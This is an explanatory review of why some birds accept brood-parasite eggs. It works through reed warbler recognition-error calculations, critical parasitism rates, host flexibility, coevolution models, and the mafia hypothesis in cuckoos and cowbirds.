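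A rejecter with a cuckoo egg in its nest removes the wrong egg 30% of the time. The cuckoo egg then stays, and the pair raises no young of its own. The other 70% of the time, the rejecter removes the cuckoo egg and keeps an average of 2.5 of its own, after losing one to the cuckoo and cracking an average of 0.5. The rejecter's overall average is therefore 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.75.

The calculation assumes that a rejecter mistakenly removes eggs in 30% of nests without a cuckoo egg. Warblers that do so remove 1.2 of their own eggs on average. A rejecter therefore keeps an average of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 3.64 eggs, which Davies rounds to 3.6.

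If cuckoos lay in a share *q* of nests, acceptors and rejecters do equally well when

4(1 − *q*) = 3.6(1 − *q*) + 1.75*q*.

This simplifies to 0.4(1 − *q*) = 1.75*q*, so *q* is 0.4 / 2.15, or about 19%. Without rounding, *q* would be about 17%.

Cuckoos parasitised 22% of the reed warbler nests on Davies and Brooke's study sites in 1985 and 9% in 1986, and the average for Britain is 6%. The table gives the average number of eggs that each kind of bird would keep at these rates.

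| Share of nests parasitised | Acceptor | Rejecter |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Britain) | 3.76 | 3.49 |
| 9% (study sites, 1986) | 3.64 | 3.43 |
| 22% (study sites, 1985) | 3.12 | 3.19 |

Rejecting a good copy would have been worthwhile only in 1985, and then by about 2%. The warblers' behaviour roughly fits this. They kept 97% of the model eggs that resembled their own and 81% of real cuckoo eggs.

The result depends heavily on the 30% error rate. The next table uses the same unrounded figures but varies how often a rejecter makes a mistake, with or without a cuckoo egg in the nest.

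| Nests in which a rejecter makes a mistake | Critical parasitism rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 40% | 24% |

At the British average of 6% parasitism, rejecting would be better if warblers made mistakes in fewer than about 12% of nests. Cracked eggs matter much less, because if warblers made mistakes in 30% of nests but never cracked their own eggs, the parasitism rate above which rejecting is better would fall only from 17% to about 15%.

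Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, calculated how often a rejecter can make mistakes before it does worse than an acceptor. She assumed that a rejecter catches only 19% of well-matched cuckoo eggs, the rate at Wicken Fen, and loses one egg with each mistake. At 1% parasitism, the limit is a mistake in about 0.5% of nests. At 6% parasitism, it is about 3%, compared with 12% in the other calculation. The 19% is an average for a population in which many birds did not try to reject, so Lindholm probably underestimates what a determined rejecter would gain.

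The reed warbler figures also show how much evidence a bird should need before it removes an odd-looking egg. If the egg is a cuckoo's, removing it saves 2.5 of the warbler's own eggs, and if it isn't, removing it loses the warbler 1.2. At 6% parasitism, the warbler should remove the egg only if eggs that odd turn up at least 7.5 times as often in parasitised nests as in unparasitised ones. At 22% parasitism, 1.7 times as often is enough.

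A dunnock that finds a speckled brown egg among its plain turquoise ones has far better evidence that the egg is foreign than a host that finds a good copy. The risk of rejecting one of its own eggs by mistake can therefore justify a host accepting a good copy, but it is a poor reason to accept an egg of completely the wrong colour.

### Hosts that adjust their defence to the risk

If rejection is better in some years and places than in others, a bird would do best to reject only when the risk is high. Davies and Brooke tested for this flexibility in 1985–86 by adding a well-matched model egg to reed warbler nests, after showing some of the birds a stuffed cuckoo there. According to *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, the warblers rejected 9 of 23 eggs after seeing the cuckoo and only 1 of 25 without it. Davies gives a higher rejection rate, 56%, for warblers that had seen the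 cuckoo.

Many birds still kept the egg. If a cuckoo at the nest were proof of parasitism, all of them should have rejected it, because rejecting leaves 1.75 eggs and accepting leaves none. By the same calculation, they should reject whenever the chance of parasitism is above 19%. Davies points out that cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying, and that nobody knows how warblers judge the risk.

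Cuckoos then became scarce at Wicken Fen. They parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests in 1985, 2–6% in 1995–97 and 1% in 2012. Davies reports that the proportion of nests where warblers rejected badly matched model eggs fell from 75% to 25% over the first twelve years. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports rejection at 31 of 42 nests in 1985–86, 32 of 126 in 1997 and 11 of 59 in 2012. Its summary gives a fall from 61% to 11% over the whole period.

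Selection alone seems too slow to explain the change in the warblers. A fall from 75% to 25% means that the ratio of rejecters to acceptors went from 3:1 to 1:3, a ninefold change. If a generation takes one year, acceptors would have had to do about 20% better than rejecters every year for twelve years. In the calculation above, acceptors do only about 11% better even when there are no cuckoos. Their advantage should be smaller still with badly matched eggs, which are easier to tell apart. Brooke, Davies and David Noble also concluded from a fuller genetic model that the decline was too fast to be only genetic.

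*Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports that defences varied as much between birds facing different risks in a single year as they did over the three decades, although acceptors moving in from elsewhere might have sped up the change. The warblers had not simply become less aggressive, since 6 of 12 pairs mobbed a model jay near the nest in 1987–88 and 5 of 13 did in 2002. Pairs were more likely to reject a badly matched egg if more of their neighbours' nests were parasitised when they laid, but this was statistically significant only when all the years were combined, not within 1985–86 alone.

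Lindholm found the same pattern across Britain in the 1990s. She compared Wicken Fen with three places where cuckoos parasitised few or no reed warblers, and the birds rejected fewer model eggs where parasitism was rarer. Young reed warblers settle nearly 50 km from their birthplace on average, so these populations probably differ little genetically. Lindholm also moved 35 warblers from Wicken Fen to Llangorse Lake, a Welsh site with no cuckoos in the reedbed, to see whether they would behave like their new neighbours. She found only two of their nests, too few to show much, and both pairs accepted the model egg.

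Lindholm's observations of individual birds are more informative. At Llangorse Lake and another site with almost no parasitism, some warblers clearly noticed something wrong with a model egg, pecking it hard up to 100 times in half an hour, but then kept it. At Wicken Fen, birds that pecked a model then rejected it. Lindholm also painted one of the Llangorse warblers' own eggs brown. The birds could break this egg, and they rejected it more often than the hard models. A low rejection rate therefore doesn't show that a host cannot recognise foreign eggs.

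Seeing a stuffed cuckoo did not make the warblers at Lindholm's two sites reject more eggs. At Llangorse Lake, even displaying one in the reeds for hours each day while playing cuckoo calls did not increase rejection. At Wicken Fen, the effect of a stuffed or model cuckoo disappeared as real cuckoos became rare. In 1997, warblers there rejected 5 of 30 well-matched eggs after seeing a dummy cuckoo and 6 of 39 without seeing one.

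In *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, Thorogood and Davies (2016) tested 82 host pairs at Wicken Fen when cuckoos parasitised about 5% of nests. Each pair saw a model cuckoo or a harmless model parrot at its own nest, and one of these models on a neighbour's territory, where recorded alarm calls attracted its attention. The researchers then painted brown spots on one of the pair's eggs. Rejection rose only among pairs that had seen a cuckoo in both places. Seeing one twice at their own nest did not have the same effect. Thorogood and Davies think that one sighting may be unreliable because cuckoos look like hawks and don't lay in every nest they visit. Alarmed neighbours make it more likely that the bird is a cuckoo and that it is active nearby.

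Finding one foreign egg can make a host more likely to reject the next. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, studied the grey bushchat, a small bird in south-western China that lays blue eggs. Cuckoos, which also lay blue eggs there, parasitise 13–26% of its nests. Bushchats rejected a blue model egg at only 1 of 18 nests but a pure white finch egg at 14 of 15. At 11 other nests, the team added a blue model after the birds had rejected a white egg, and the birds rejected the blue model at 6.

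Li and colleagues probably did not just select the more discriminating birds, because nearly all bushchats reject white eggs. Timing is a more serious problem, because the second egg arrived later in incubation, when the birds had had longer to learn what their own eggs looked like. Ideally, the team would also have given a blue egg to birds that had kept the white one, but too few birds kept it. The bushchats could lift the eggs out without obvious damage, so if rejection harms them, it is probably through recognition errors.

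Other hosts show no such adjustment. The azure-winged magpies that Jiang and colleagues tested did not reject significantly more eggs after cuckoos arrived in spring. Rejection also did not depend on the female's boldness, which the team measured by how close a pole could come before she left the nest.

Ye and Yang (2026), in *Divergent Egg‐Rejection Strategies Between Laying and Incubation Periods in the Green‐Backed Tit*, also found no seasonal change. The tits accepted every white egg during laying and rejected over 90% during incubation. This difference probably had little to do with risk, because females cover their eggs with nest material until the clutch is complete and cannot see a foreign egg before then.

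These exceptions are compatible with an equilibrium. A magpie that can easily tell a quail egg from its own loses little by staying ready to reject one, so it has little reason to stop rejecting when there are no cuckoos. A reed warbler facing a good copy has much more to lose, because it might reject its own egg by mistake. But the Wicken Fen warblers also stopped rejecting badly matched eggs, which should have been easy to recognise. Recognition errors explain this less well, unless birds become less careful about all eggs when they see few cuckoos.

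### Do birds in unparasitised nests lose many eggs?

The equilibrium argument depends on rejecters losing eggs through their own mistakes when no cuckoo has visited. In Thorogood and Davies's two experiments, 22 pairs rejected at least one egg, and four of them mistakenly removed one or more of their unaltered eggs. But all these nests contained an egg with painted spots. Birds might make far fewer mistakes when nothing in the nest looks wrong, and the reed warbler calculation assumes the same error rate in both cases.

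Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues (2016), in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, looked for these losses in eight populations of seven European species. They numbered the eggs with ink and checked each nest daily from nest building until the sixth day of incubation. They counted only nests that lost a single egg, since losing more would suggest a predator. They treated every lost egg as a recognition error, which should overestimate the cost of rejection.

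To find the critical parasitism rate *p*\*, they used the formula

*p*\* = Δ*F* / ((*F* − 1)(1 − *c*)).

Here *F* is the clutch size, Δ*F* is the number of its own eggs that a rejecter loses by mistake, and *c* is the share of the host's remaining young that survive beside the parasite, which is normally zero for an evicting cuckoo. Great reed warblers in Hungary lost four eggs in 54 nests, or 0.074 eggs per nest, from clutches averaging 4.83 eggs. If all the birds were rejecters, the critical rate would be 0.074 / 3.83, or 1.9%.

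If only some birds are rejecters, those birds must have made all the mistakes, so each of them loses more through mistakes. Stokke and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation assuming that 100%, 50% or 25% of birds could reject eggs, and again using the share that had rejected badly matched eggs in experiments. The last column below gives the lowest and highest results.

| Population | Nests that lost one egg | Rejection of badly matched eggs | Nests parasitised | Critical rate |
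|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great reed warbler, Hungary | 4 of 54 | 95% | 59% | 1.9–7.7% |
| Great reed warbler, Spain | 6 of 86 | not available | 12% | 1.9–7.7% |
| Reed warbler, Spain | 17 of 229 | 13% | 2% | 2.9–23.3% |
| Marsh warbler, Bulgaria | 1 of 157 | 88% | 28% | 0.2–0.7% |
| Olivaceous warbler, Bulgaria | 1 of 113 | 91% | 27% | 0.3–1.2% |
| Corn bunting, Bulgaria | 1 of 118 | 57% | 15% | 0.2–0.9% |
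| Chaffinch, Norway | 0 of 38 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| Brambling, Norway | 0 of 57 | 78% | 0% | 0% |

Parasitism was at or above the critical rate in every population except the Spanish reed warblers, so recognition errors should not stop rejection from spreading or persisting in the other seven. Stokke and colleagues conclude that recognition errors are probably a minor cost for most hosts. They may matter for reed warblers, whose eggs vary within a clutch and whose cuckoos lay closely matching eggs.

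The true number of mistakes is probably even lower than these figures. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that cuckoos visited 12% of reed warbler nests and took some of the eggs without laying their own. Someone who checks nests once a day can't distinguish these thefts from recognition errors, so Stokke and colleagues recommend filming the nests.

However, their formula assumes that rejecters always remove the cuckoo egg and never crack their own. If Spanish reed warblers picked the wrong egg 30% of the time and cracked an average of 0.5 of their own eggs each time they picked correctly, their lowest critical rate would rise from 2.9% to about 5%. The same correction would make little difference for the Hungarian great reed warblers, because cuckoos parasitise more than half of their nests.

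Lost eggs may also understate the cost of rejection. A reed warbler that rejects only when alarmed will make few mistakes in a quiet nest, but it might make many if it were always on guard. The Spanish losses come to 0.074 eggs per nest, about a fifth of the 0.36 that Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik assumed for a rejecter. But if only a quarter of the Spanish birds were rejecters, each would have lost about 0.3 eggs, close to the assumed figure. The study therefore doesn't rule out an equilibrium in reed warblers.

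This objection is much weaker for marsh and olivaceous warblers. Around nine in ten of these birds rejected badly matched eggs, yet each population lost only one egg in more than 100 nests. A host can evidently be ready to reject a badly matched egg while losing almost none of its own. Unless dunnocks are much more prone to mistakes, recognition errors poorly explain why they keep cuckoo eggs.

The chaffinch and brambling results are less certain, because mistakes in several per cent of nests could easily go unseen in samples this small. But if mistakes are as rare as they seem, very occasional parasitism would be enough to maintain rejection. Cuckoos sometimes lay in chaffinch nests, which account for 325 of the roughly 58,000 European records of parasitism that Stokke had collected. If rejection does little harm, that would also help explain how boat-tailed grackles kept it for thousands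 of years without cowbirds.

The Bulgarian corn buntings fit the equilibrium explanation least well. They lost hardly any eggs, and cuckoos parasitised about 15% of their nests, yet they rejected only 57% of badly matched eggs. Stokke and colleagues suggest that parasitism varies from place to place and that birds that accept cuckoo eggs move in from lightly parasitised areas. In one Italian study, cuckoos had parasitised only 1.4% of corn bunting nests.

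An equilibrium is easier to reach if the parasite doesn't destroy the whole brood. Suppose a rejecter with four eggs loses an average of 0.04 eggs per nest through mistakes. The critical parasitism rate is 1.3% if an acceptor raises none of its own young beside the parasite, but 6.7% if it raises 80% of those that remain. This could help explain acceptance in the red-winged blackbird, which loses relatively little to cowbirds. Even so, 6.7% is a low threshold for a common cowbird host.

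### Long breeding seasons in Australia

A long breeding season can also reduce what a host loses to a parasite. The splendid fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, accepts the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, which closely resemble its own. In 1996 Lesley and Michael Brooker published a 17-year study of these wrens in Western Australia and argued that acceptance could be stable. Davies explains that the breeding season in Australia can last five months, so a pair that loses its first brood to a cuckoo has time to try again. Pairs that have already raised young are less likely to breed again that year, because the young stay on the territory and space there is limited. A parasitised pair may therefore catch up with its neighbours by the end of the season.

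The Brookers went further and argued that acceptance could be stable however little hosts lose by rejecting. Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem, in *Acceptance by the splendid fairy-wren of parasitism by Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo*, showed that this works only under very particular conditions. Suppose an unparasitised brood produces three young. The cuckoo removes one egg when it lays, so a pair that ejects the cuckoo egg raises two. If pairs stop breeding once they have more than three young, an acceptor eventually raises two full broods, or six young. A pair that ejects cuckoo eggs does worse, raising five young if a cuckoo finds one of its broods and four if it finds both.

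But if pairs stop once they have more than two young, the result reverses. An acceptor stops after one full brood of three. A parasitised pair that ejects the egg has only two young after its first brood, so it breeds again and ends up with five, or four if a cuckoo finds the second brood too. According to Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem, a limit of three or six young favours acceptance, while a limit of two, four, five or seven does not. Even at three or six, acceptance is favoured only if every brood either survives whole or fails completely.

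The Brookers also overlooked desertion. A wren that abandons the parasitised nest and starts again raises as many young as an acceptor, and it saves the time and effort of feeding a cuckoo. The Brookers had suggested that pairs on good territories would do equally well accepting or rejecting, although less successful pairs would benefit from rejecting. Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem replied that selection would still favour rejection, because some of the successful pairs' offspring end up on poor territories.

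In their published reply, the Brookers agreed that acceptance can be better than rejection only if rejection has some cost. They added that even when the cost is fairly large, hosts should reject if parasitism is common enough. For reed warblers, they cited a critical parasitism rate of 19–41% from Davies, Brooke and Kacelnik (1996).

A long season still makes equilibrium more plausible, because parasitism does less harm when a pair can breed again, and even a small loss from mistaken rejections can then favour acceptance. Suppose a rejecter loses 0.05 young to mistakes in an unparasitised season. If rejecting a cuckoo saves 2.5 young, selection favours rejection only when the parasitism rate exceeds about 2%. If the pair could have made up most of the loss by breeding again, so that rejection saves only 0.2 young, that threshold is 20%.

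But Rodríguez-Gironés and Lotem point out that small losses to cuckoos also mean weak selection for rejection. So the wrens could still be in evolutionary lag despite their long history with the cuckoo, and the available data fit either explanation.

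## How parasites change as host defences spread

The calculations so far hold the parasitism rate fixed while the host evolves. But cuckoos need acceptors to raise their chicks, so as rejection spreads, more cuckoo eggs fail and fewer cuckoos hatch. Parasitism may then fall below the critical rate before every host has become a rejecter. Cuckoos may also evolve eggs that look more like the host's, and some parasites seem to destroy the nests of hosts that reject.

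### Rejection makes cuckoos scarcer

In *Modeling the population dynamics of a cuckoo-host association*, Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues (1993) worked out how cuckoo numbers and host genes change together. They wanted to explain events in Nagano, Japan, where cuckoos had switched hosts within 60 years and were parasitising nearly 80% of azure-winged magpie nests in some areas.

The model has one cuckoo population and one host population, with no migration. Each host inherits a tendency to accept or reject cuckoo eggs, and a pair rejects if either partner does. Acceptor pairs raise no young from a parasitised nest, while rejecter pairs raise most of their brood. When cuckoos are rare, rejecters do slightly worse than acceptors because they sometimes damage or throw out their own eggs.

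Takasu (1999), in *The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites*, explains the result. At first all the hosts accept cuckoo eggs, so the cuckoos do well and, unless hosts are scarce, parasitise nests at above the critical rate. When a few rejecters appear, they leave more young than the acceptors and begin to spread. More cuckoo eggs then fail, so the cuckoo population shrinks. The rejecters' advantage shrinks too, and disappears when parasitism has fallen to the critical rate.

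If nearly all the hosts reject at first, cuckoos become very rare. The few acceptors then do better than the rejecters and increase, which lets the cuckoos recover. The population settles with both kinds of host, whichever kind is more common at first.

A simplified calculation shows how many hosts end up rejecting. Suppose that, with parasitism at the critical rate and every host accepting, each female cuckoo would leave *R* daughters that survive to breed. If a share *r* of host pairs reject, she leaves *R*(1 − *r*). The cuckoo population is steady when this equals one, so

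*r* = 1 − 1/*R*.

If *R* is 2, half the pairs reject, and if it is 10, 90% do, but no value of *R* gives 100%. The share of individual birds that reject is lower, because a pair rejects if either partner does. If birds pair at random and half of them are rejecters, 75% of pairs will reject.

If *R* is below 1, cuckoos never become common enough for rejection to be worthwhile, so hosts keep accepting their eggs. *R* rises with host abundance and with cuckoos' ability to find host nests. Takasu and colleagues found that rejection cannot evolve when the product of these two quantities is below a certain value. A host that accepts cuckoo eggs may therefore have lived with cuckoos for a very long time.

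When rejection does evolve in the model, it spreads within several hundred years. Davies and Brooke earlier estimated several thousand years, but they assumed a constant parasitism rate. In the model, cuckoos are most common before rejection spreads, so selection for rejection is strongest when rejecters are rare. The low parasitism rates that biologists measure today may result from the defence, in which case estimates based on them would understate how fast it spread. Takasu concludes that most cuckoos and their hosts are close to equilibrium and that the intermediate rejection rates of many cuckoo hosts are permanent.

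Even if rejection did the host no harm, it might not reach 100%, because the cuckoos could die out first. Rejection would then make no difference to the host, so chance would decide whether it disappeared or became universal. The buntings of south-western China, which reject most odd eggs but hardly ever meet a cuckoo, could be at this stage.

The model predicts that parasitism in a settled population will be near the critical rate, but some of the field evidence contradicts this. Among the Hungarian great reed warblers that Stokke and colleagues studied, parasitism was more than seven times the critical rate, although the birds rejected nearly all badly matched eggs. If they rejected real cuckoo eggs as often, cuckoos should have become scarce there long ago. The most likely reason they haven't is that the cuckoo eggs resemble the warblers' own, and the model leaves out mimicry.

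The reed warblers at Wicken Fen don't fit the model well either. Their falling rejection rate should have let the cuckoos recover, but cuckoos were still scarce there in 2012. Something other than rejection was probably keeping cuckoo numbers down. The warblers' flexibility is a smaller problem for the model. Takasu argues that the result would be much the same if individual birds adjusted to the risk, as long as they rejected only when the risk was high enough.

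### A parasite with many hosts

*Why Do All Host Species Not Show Defense Against Avian Brood Parasitism* (Takasu, 1998) extends the model to a parasite that lays in the nests of several species without preferring any, roughly as the brown-headed cowbird does. Rejection harms some of these hosts more than others, so each has its own critical rate, but all face the same parasite population.

Suppose there are three host species, with critical rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, and cowbirds parasitise 15% of the nests of each. Rejection will spread in the first two hosts but not in the third. As it spreads, the cowbirds decline. If parasitism settles at 10%, rejection will continue to spread in the first host until every bird rejects, because 10% is well above that host's critical rate. The second host will keep a mixture of acceptors and rejecters, and the third will remain entirely acceptors. Parasitism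 can match only one of the three critical rates at a time, so only one host can have a stable mixture.

Which host has a mixture of accepters and rejecters depends on how common each host is. If the first host is by far the most common, its rejection alone could reduce parasitism to 2%, and the other two would never evolve a defence. A species may therefore accept cowbird eggs because a different species rejects them. If the third host is the most common, it could raise enough cowbirds to keep parasitism at 30%. These cowbirds would keep laying in the other two hosts' nests, so both hosts would become complete rejecters.

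This could explain why, in nearly all the cowbird hosts in Davies's survey, either almost every bird is a rejecter or almost none is. Each race of the common cuckoo depends mainly on one host, so its numbers can settle at that host's critical rate, and the share of rejecters can differ widely between hosts. Davies had explained the same contrast by how fast rejection spreads. Takasu suggests surveying the hosts of other parasites to see whether those of generalists show the same pattern as cowbird hosts.

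A more demanding test would be to measure the critical rates of many cowbird hosts. If the model is right, the rejecters should all have lower critical rates than the acceptors. If acceptors merely lack the right genetic variant, there is no reason to expect this order. Takasu notes that rejecters tend to be larger birds, which would fit the model if larger birds lose less by rejecting eggs. But the eastern phoebe, an acceptor, is hard to fit to the model, because its large bill and heavy losses to cowbirds should give it a very low critical rate. In 1999 Takasu thought that estimates of host abundance and of what hosts lose by rejecting eggs were still too poor to test this properly.

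### Mimicry that improves faster than rejection

In Takasu's models, the parasite's egg never changes. Servedio and Lande, in *Coevolution of an avian host and its brood parasite*, let the appearance of both species' eggs and the host's readiness to reject eggs evolve, and let both populations change in size. They represent an egg's appearance by a single number, which they call size. The host compares the eggs in its nest and may discard one that looks unusual.

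The two species reach a stable equilibrium in which the cuckoo's egg imperfectly resembles the host's. The host's egg has shifted away from the cuckoo's and the host discriminates against unusual eggs, but both responses are fairly weak. The cuckoo's mimicry usually evolves faster and further than either. Servedio and Lande see support here for both the lag and equilibrium explanations, since the host responds more slowly than the cuckoo and its defence is still weak when evolution stops.

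This result suggests how Hungarian great reed warblers could reject nearly all badly matched eggs and still suffer heavy parasitism. Among common cuckoos, hosts that reject more foreign eggs tend to receive eggs that look more like their own. The explanation would be in doubt if biologists found hosts that had long rejected a specialist parasite's eggs without those eggs evolving to resemble the hosts' own.

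Hosts might defend themselves better if they learned from experience. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports a test on American robins in Illinois, which normally reject over 90% of cowbird-like eggs but only about half of deep blue ones. The researchers gave each nest a model egg painted like either a cowbird's or a robin's. A day later they removed the egg if it was still there and put in a deep blue one. Robins rejected the blue egg at 18 of 23 nests after a cowbird-like egg and at 9 of 20 after a robin-like egg. The rate after a robin-like egg is close to the usual one, so seeing a cowbird-like egg probably made the birds more likely to reject the blue egg.

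The same team then modelled how this kind of learning affects evolution. In the model, each host female lays two clutches in her life. She compares the largest egg in the nest with the second largest, and the bigger the difference, the more likely she is to throw out the largest. "Size" again stands for any feature of the egg. Her threshold is the difference at which she throws out the largest egg half the time. If she throws out an egg from her first clutch, whether it is a cowbird's or her own, her threshold is lower for the second.

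In the model, when hosts learn more from a rejection, they also evolve to be stricter from the start. The cowbird's eggs change faster than the host's. With two female cowbirds for every 100 host females, and ten eggs from each cowbird, 20% of nests are parasitised. At that rate, moderate learning leads to better mimicry. With very strong learning, the cowbird's eggs become smaller than the host's, because hosts discard only unusually large eggs. Hosts then throw out more of their own eggs by mistake and evolve to be less strict. When parasitism is much heavier, the cowbird's eggs become smaller however much the hosts learn.

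Some of these results depend on the model's assumption that hosts reject only large eggs. Real hosts could also start to reject small ones, as the researchers acknowledge. The model also has a single host, while real cowbirds lay in the nests of many species and so cannot evolve to match the robin alone. The robins in the experiment received both foreign eggs within about two days, so it doesn't show whether they remain stricter in their next clutch, as the model assumes. The model predicts that learning to recognise one's own eggs matters more in hosts whose parasites are better mimics. Biologists have not yet tested this in most hosts, and the prediction would be wrong if hosts of poor mimics depended on such learning just as much.

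### Hosts that vary their own eggs

A host can also defend itself by laying eggs that are hard to copy, as drongos do. If this works well enough, the host is under less selection to notice small differences between eggs. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, tested this idea in southern Zambia on three small warbler species that are, or probably once were, hosts of the cuckoo finch, whose chick usually outcompetes all of the host's own young.

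They put eggs from other females of the same species into the warblers' nests and recorded which ones the birds rejected. They combined ten measures of colour, brightness and pattern into a single distance between any two eggs. In the table below, variation is the average distance between eggs from different nests. The detectable difference is the distance that three-quarters of the rejected eggs exceeded, so a lower figure means finer discrimination.

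| Host | Nests parasitised | Variation between females | Detectable difference | Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | over 19% | 0.651 | 0.467 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | none recorded | 0.461 | 0.374 | not calculated |
| Red-faced cisticola | over 8% | 0.381 | 0.283 | 52% |

The prinia has the most varied eggs and discriminates least finely, while the red-faced cisticola has the least varied eggs and discriminates most finely. To compare the two defences, Spottiswoode and Stevens used the birds' choices to predict how they would respond to real cuckoo finch eggs, paired at random with host eggs. They predicted that both hosts would reject about half. The cuckoo finch's eggs match the cisticola's more closely than the prinia's, which offsets the cisticola's finer discrimination.

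The evidence for a trade-off is weaker than it looks in the table. In all three species, the detectable difference is between 72% and 81% of the average difference between females. The percentages could be this close even if the species discriminated equally well, because prinias lay more varied eggs and so the foreign eggs in their nests may have differed more from their own. Spottiswoode and Stevens chose difficult matches for all three species, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. A better test would give each species eggs that differ from its own by the same amounts. If prinias then rejected eggs that differed as little as those cisticolas rejected, there would be no trade-off to explain.

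The predicted rejection rates don't depend on this measure, but the rate for the cisticola is based on only seven cuckoo finch eggs. If the predictions are about right, hosts still accept about half of cuckoo finch eggs, although the cuckoo finch lineage split from its closest relatives about 20 million years ago.

Both defences probably have drawbacks that limit how far they can evolve. Birds that discriminate more finely run a greater risk of rejecting their own eggs, and some egg colours may provide poorer camouflage or less protection from the sun. After people moved village weavers away from cuckoos, egg colour came to vary less between females and changed in a direction that would protect the eggs better from sunlight.

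### Parasites that punish rejection

In 1979 Amotz Zahavi proposed the mafia hypothesis, that some parasites make rejection worse for the host by destroying the nests of birds that throw out the parasites' eggs. The attack comes too late to save the parasite's egg, but in the model in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014), the parasite's later young benefit if the host accepts the next egg after losing a nest.

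Manuel Soler and colleagues reported the first experimental support in 1995. They removed great spotted cuckoo eggs from magpie nests, and according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*, predators then attacked most of these nests. Nests in the comparison group were attacked less often. Other researchers looked for the same behaviour in great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan and did not find it.

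A parasite may destroy a nest because the host rejected its egg, which is known as mafia behaviour. It may also destroy a nest that is too far advanced for it to use, so that the host has to lay again and the parasite gets a chance to add its own egg. Biologists call this farming. Since either motive is possible, a destroyed nest alone is not proof of punishment.

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, designed an experiment to separate the two. In Illinois, they studied prothonotary warblers, which accept cowbird eggs. They put nest boxes on greased poles to keep out other predators. They removed cowbird eggs from some boxes and left them in others, and they made some entrances too small for cowbirds.

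| Cowbird egg | Could cowbirds enter? | Nests | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by researchers | yes | 46 | 56% |
| None laid | yes | 72 | 20% |
| Left in the nest | yes | 32 | 6% |
| Removed by researchers | not once incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| None laid | never | 16 | 0% |

The best evidence that cowbirds destroyed the warblers' nests comes from nests they could not enter. Removing a cowbird egg from these nests did not lead to any losses, so the warblers were probably not abandoning their nests because of the disturbance. Farming, in which cowbirds destroy nests so that hosts will build new ones they can parasitise, could explain the 20% loss among unparasitised nests but not the much higher loss after an egg was removed. When warblers that had lost a nest tried again, cowbirds parasitised 17 of 20 new nests (85%), compared with 36% of other nests at that time. Nests from which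 researchers removed a cowbird egg produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests where they left it.

Punishment favours acceptance only if acceptors can raise some of their own young. Suppose an acceptor raises two young, a rejecter raises three if its nest survives, and a replacement nest produces one. If parasites destroy a share *m* of rejecters' nests, rejecters average 3(1 − *m*) + *m* young, so acceptance is better when *m* is above 50%. If a replacement nest produces two young, acceptance is never better. The high rate of parasitism in the warblers' second nests therefore matters because it reduces the number of young that a replacement nest produces. Hoover and Robinson point out that hosts such as the phoebe, which lose nearly all their young to a cowbird, gain nothing by accepting. The same applies to hosts of the common cuckoo, so punishment is a poor explanation for the dunnock's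 acceptance of cuckoo eggs.

Mafia behaviour, in which parasites destroy the eggs or young of hosts that reject their eggs, may also be uncommon among cowbirds. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, used records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept the cowbird egg produced young juncos. Nests without it were more likely to produce them, the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

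The juncos are a weak test of punishment in general, because punishment should least affect hosts that lose almost everything by accepting cowbird eggs. The researchers also removed eggs for other purposes, not in a planned experiment. But if most cowbirds punished rejection, more of those 116 nests should have failed. Turner and colleagues think punishment may be limited to certain places or even to a few females.

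### When punishment leads to acceptance

Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016), in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, modelled a population of farming parasites, mafia parasites and parasites that never destroy nests. Some hosts always accept parasite eggs and some always reject them. Others reject at first but accept after losing a nest, some only if the loss was a punishment and some after any attack. A mafia parasite returns to a host that rejected its egg and keeps destroying that host's nests until the host accepts. This takes effort, so a mafia parasite lays no more eggs in a season than a farmer does, and usually fewer.

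If rejecting an egg harms a host less than raising the parasite's chick, the populations go through cycles. When few parasites punish rejection, hosts do best by rejecting the first egg and accepting only after punishment. Mafia parasites, which do punish rejection, then become more common because their second egg succeeds. Once they are common, hosts do better by accepting immediately. Punishment then becomes unnecessary, and parasites that lay more eggs without punishing replace the mafia. Hosts can then benefit from rejecting again.

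Suppose a mafia parasite lays three-quarters as many eggs as a farmer. The two do equally well when half of the hosts accept immediately and the other half accept only after punishment. Farmers do better than mafia parasites when more hosts accept immediately, and worse when fewer do. A small disturbance to this balance leads to larger and larger swings.

How common punishment must be depends on the host's losses. Suppose a host loses two young by raising a parasite's chick, 0.2 by rejecting the egg and one by having to nest again. In the model, accepting the egg immediately is better only if more than 60% of the parasites the host meets would punish rejection. If it loses one young by raising the chick and three by nesting again, the threshold falls to 20%. Punishment should therefore work best on hosts that lose little by raising the chick and a lot by nesting again.

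If rejecting an egg harms the host at least as much as raising the chick, there are no cycles. All the hosts accept, and the type of parasite that lays the most eggs takes over. Farming alone does not favour acceptance, because a farmer attacks before laying, whatever the host would have done with the egg. Abou Chakra and colleagues therefore conclude that when rejection does the host little harm, hosts accept only if there are mafia parasites.

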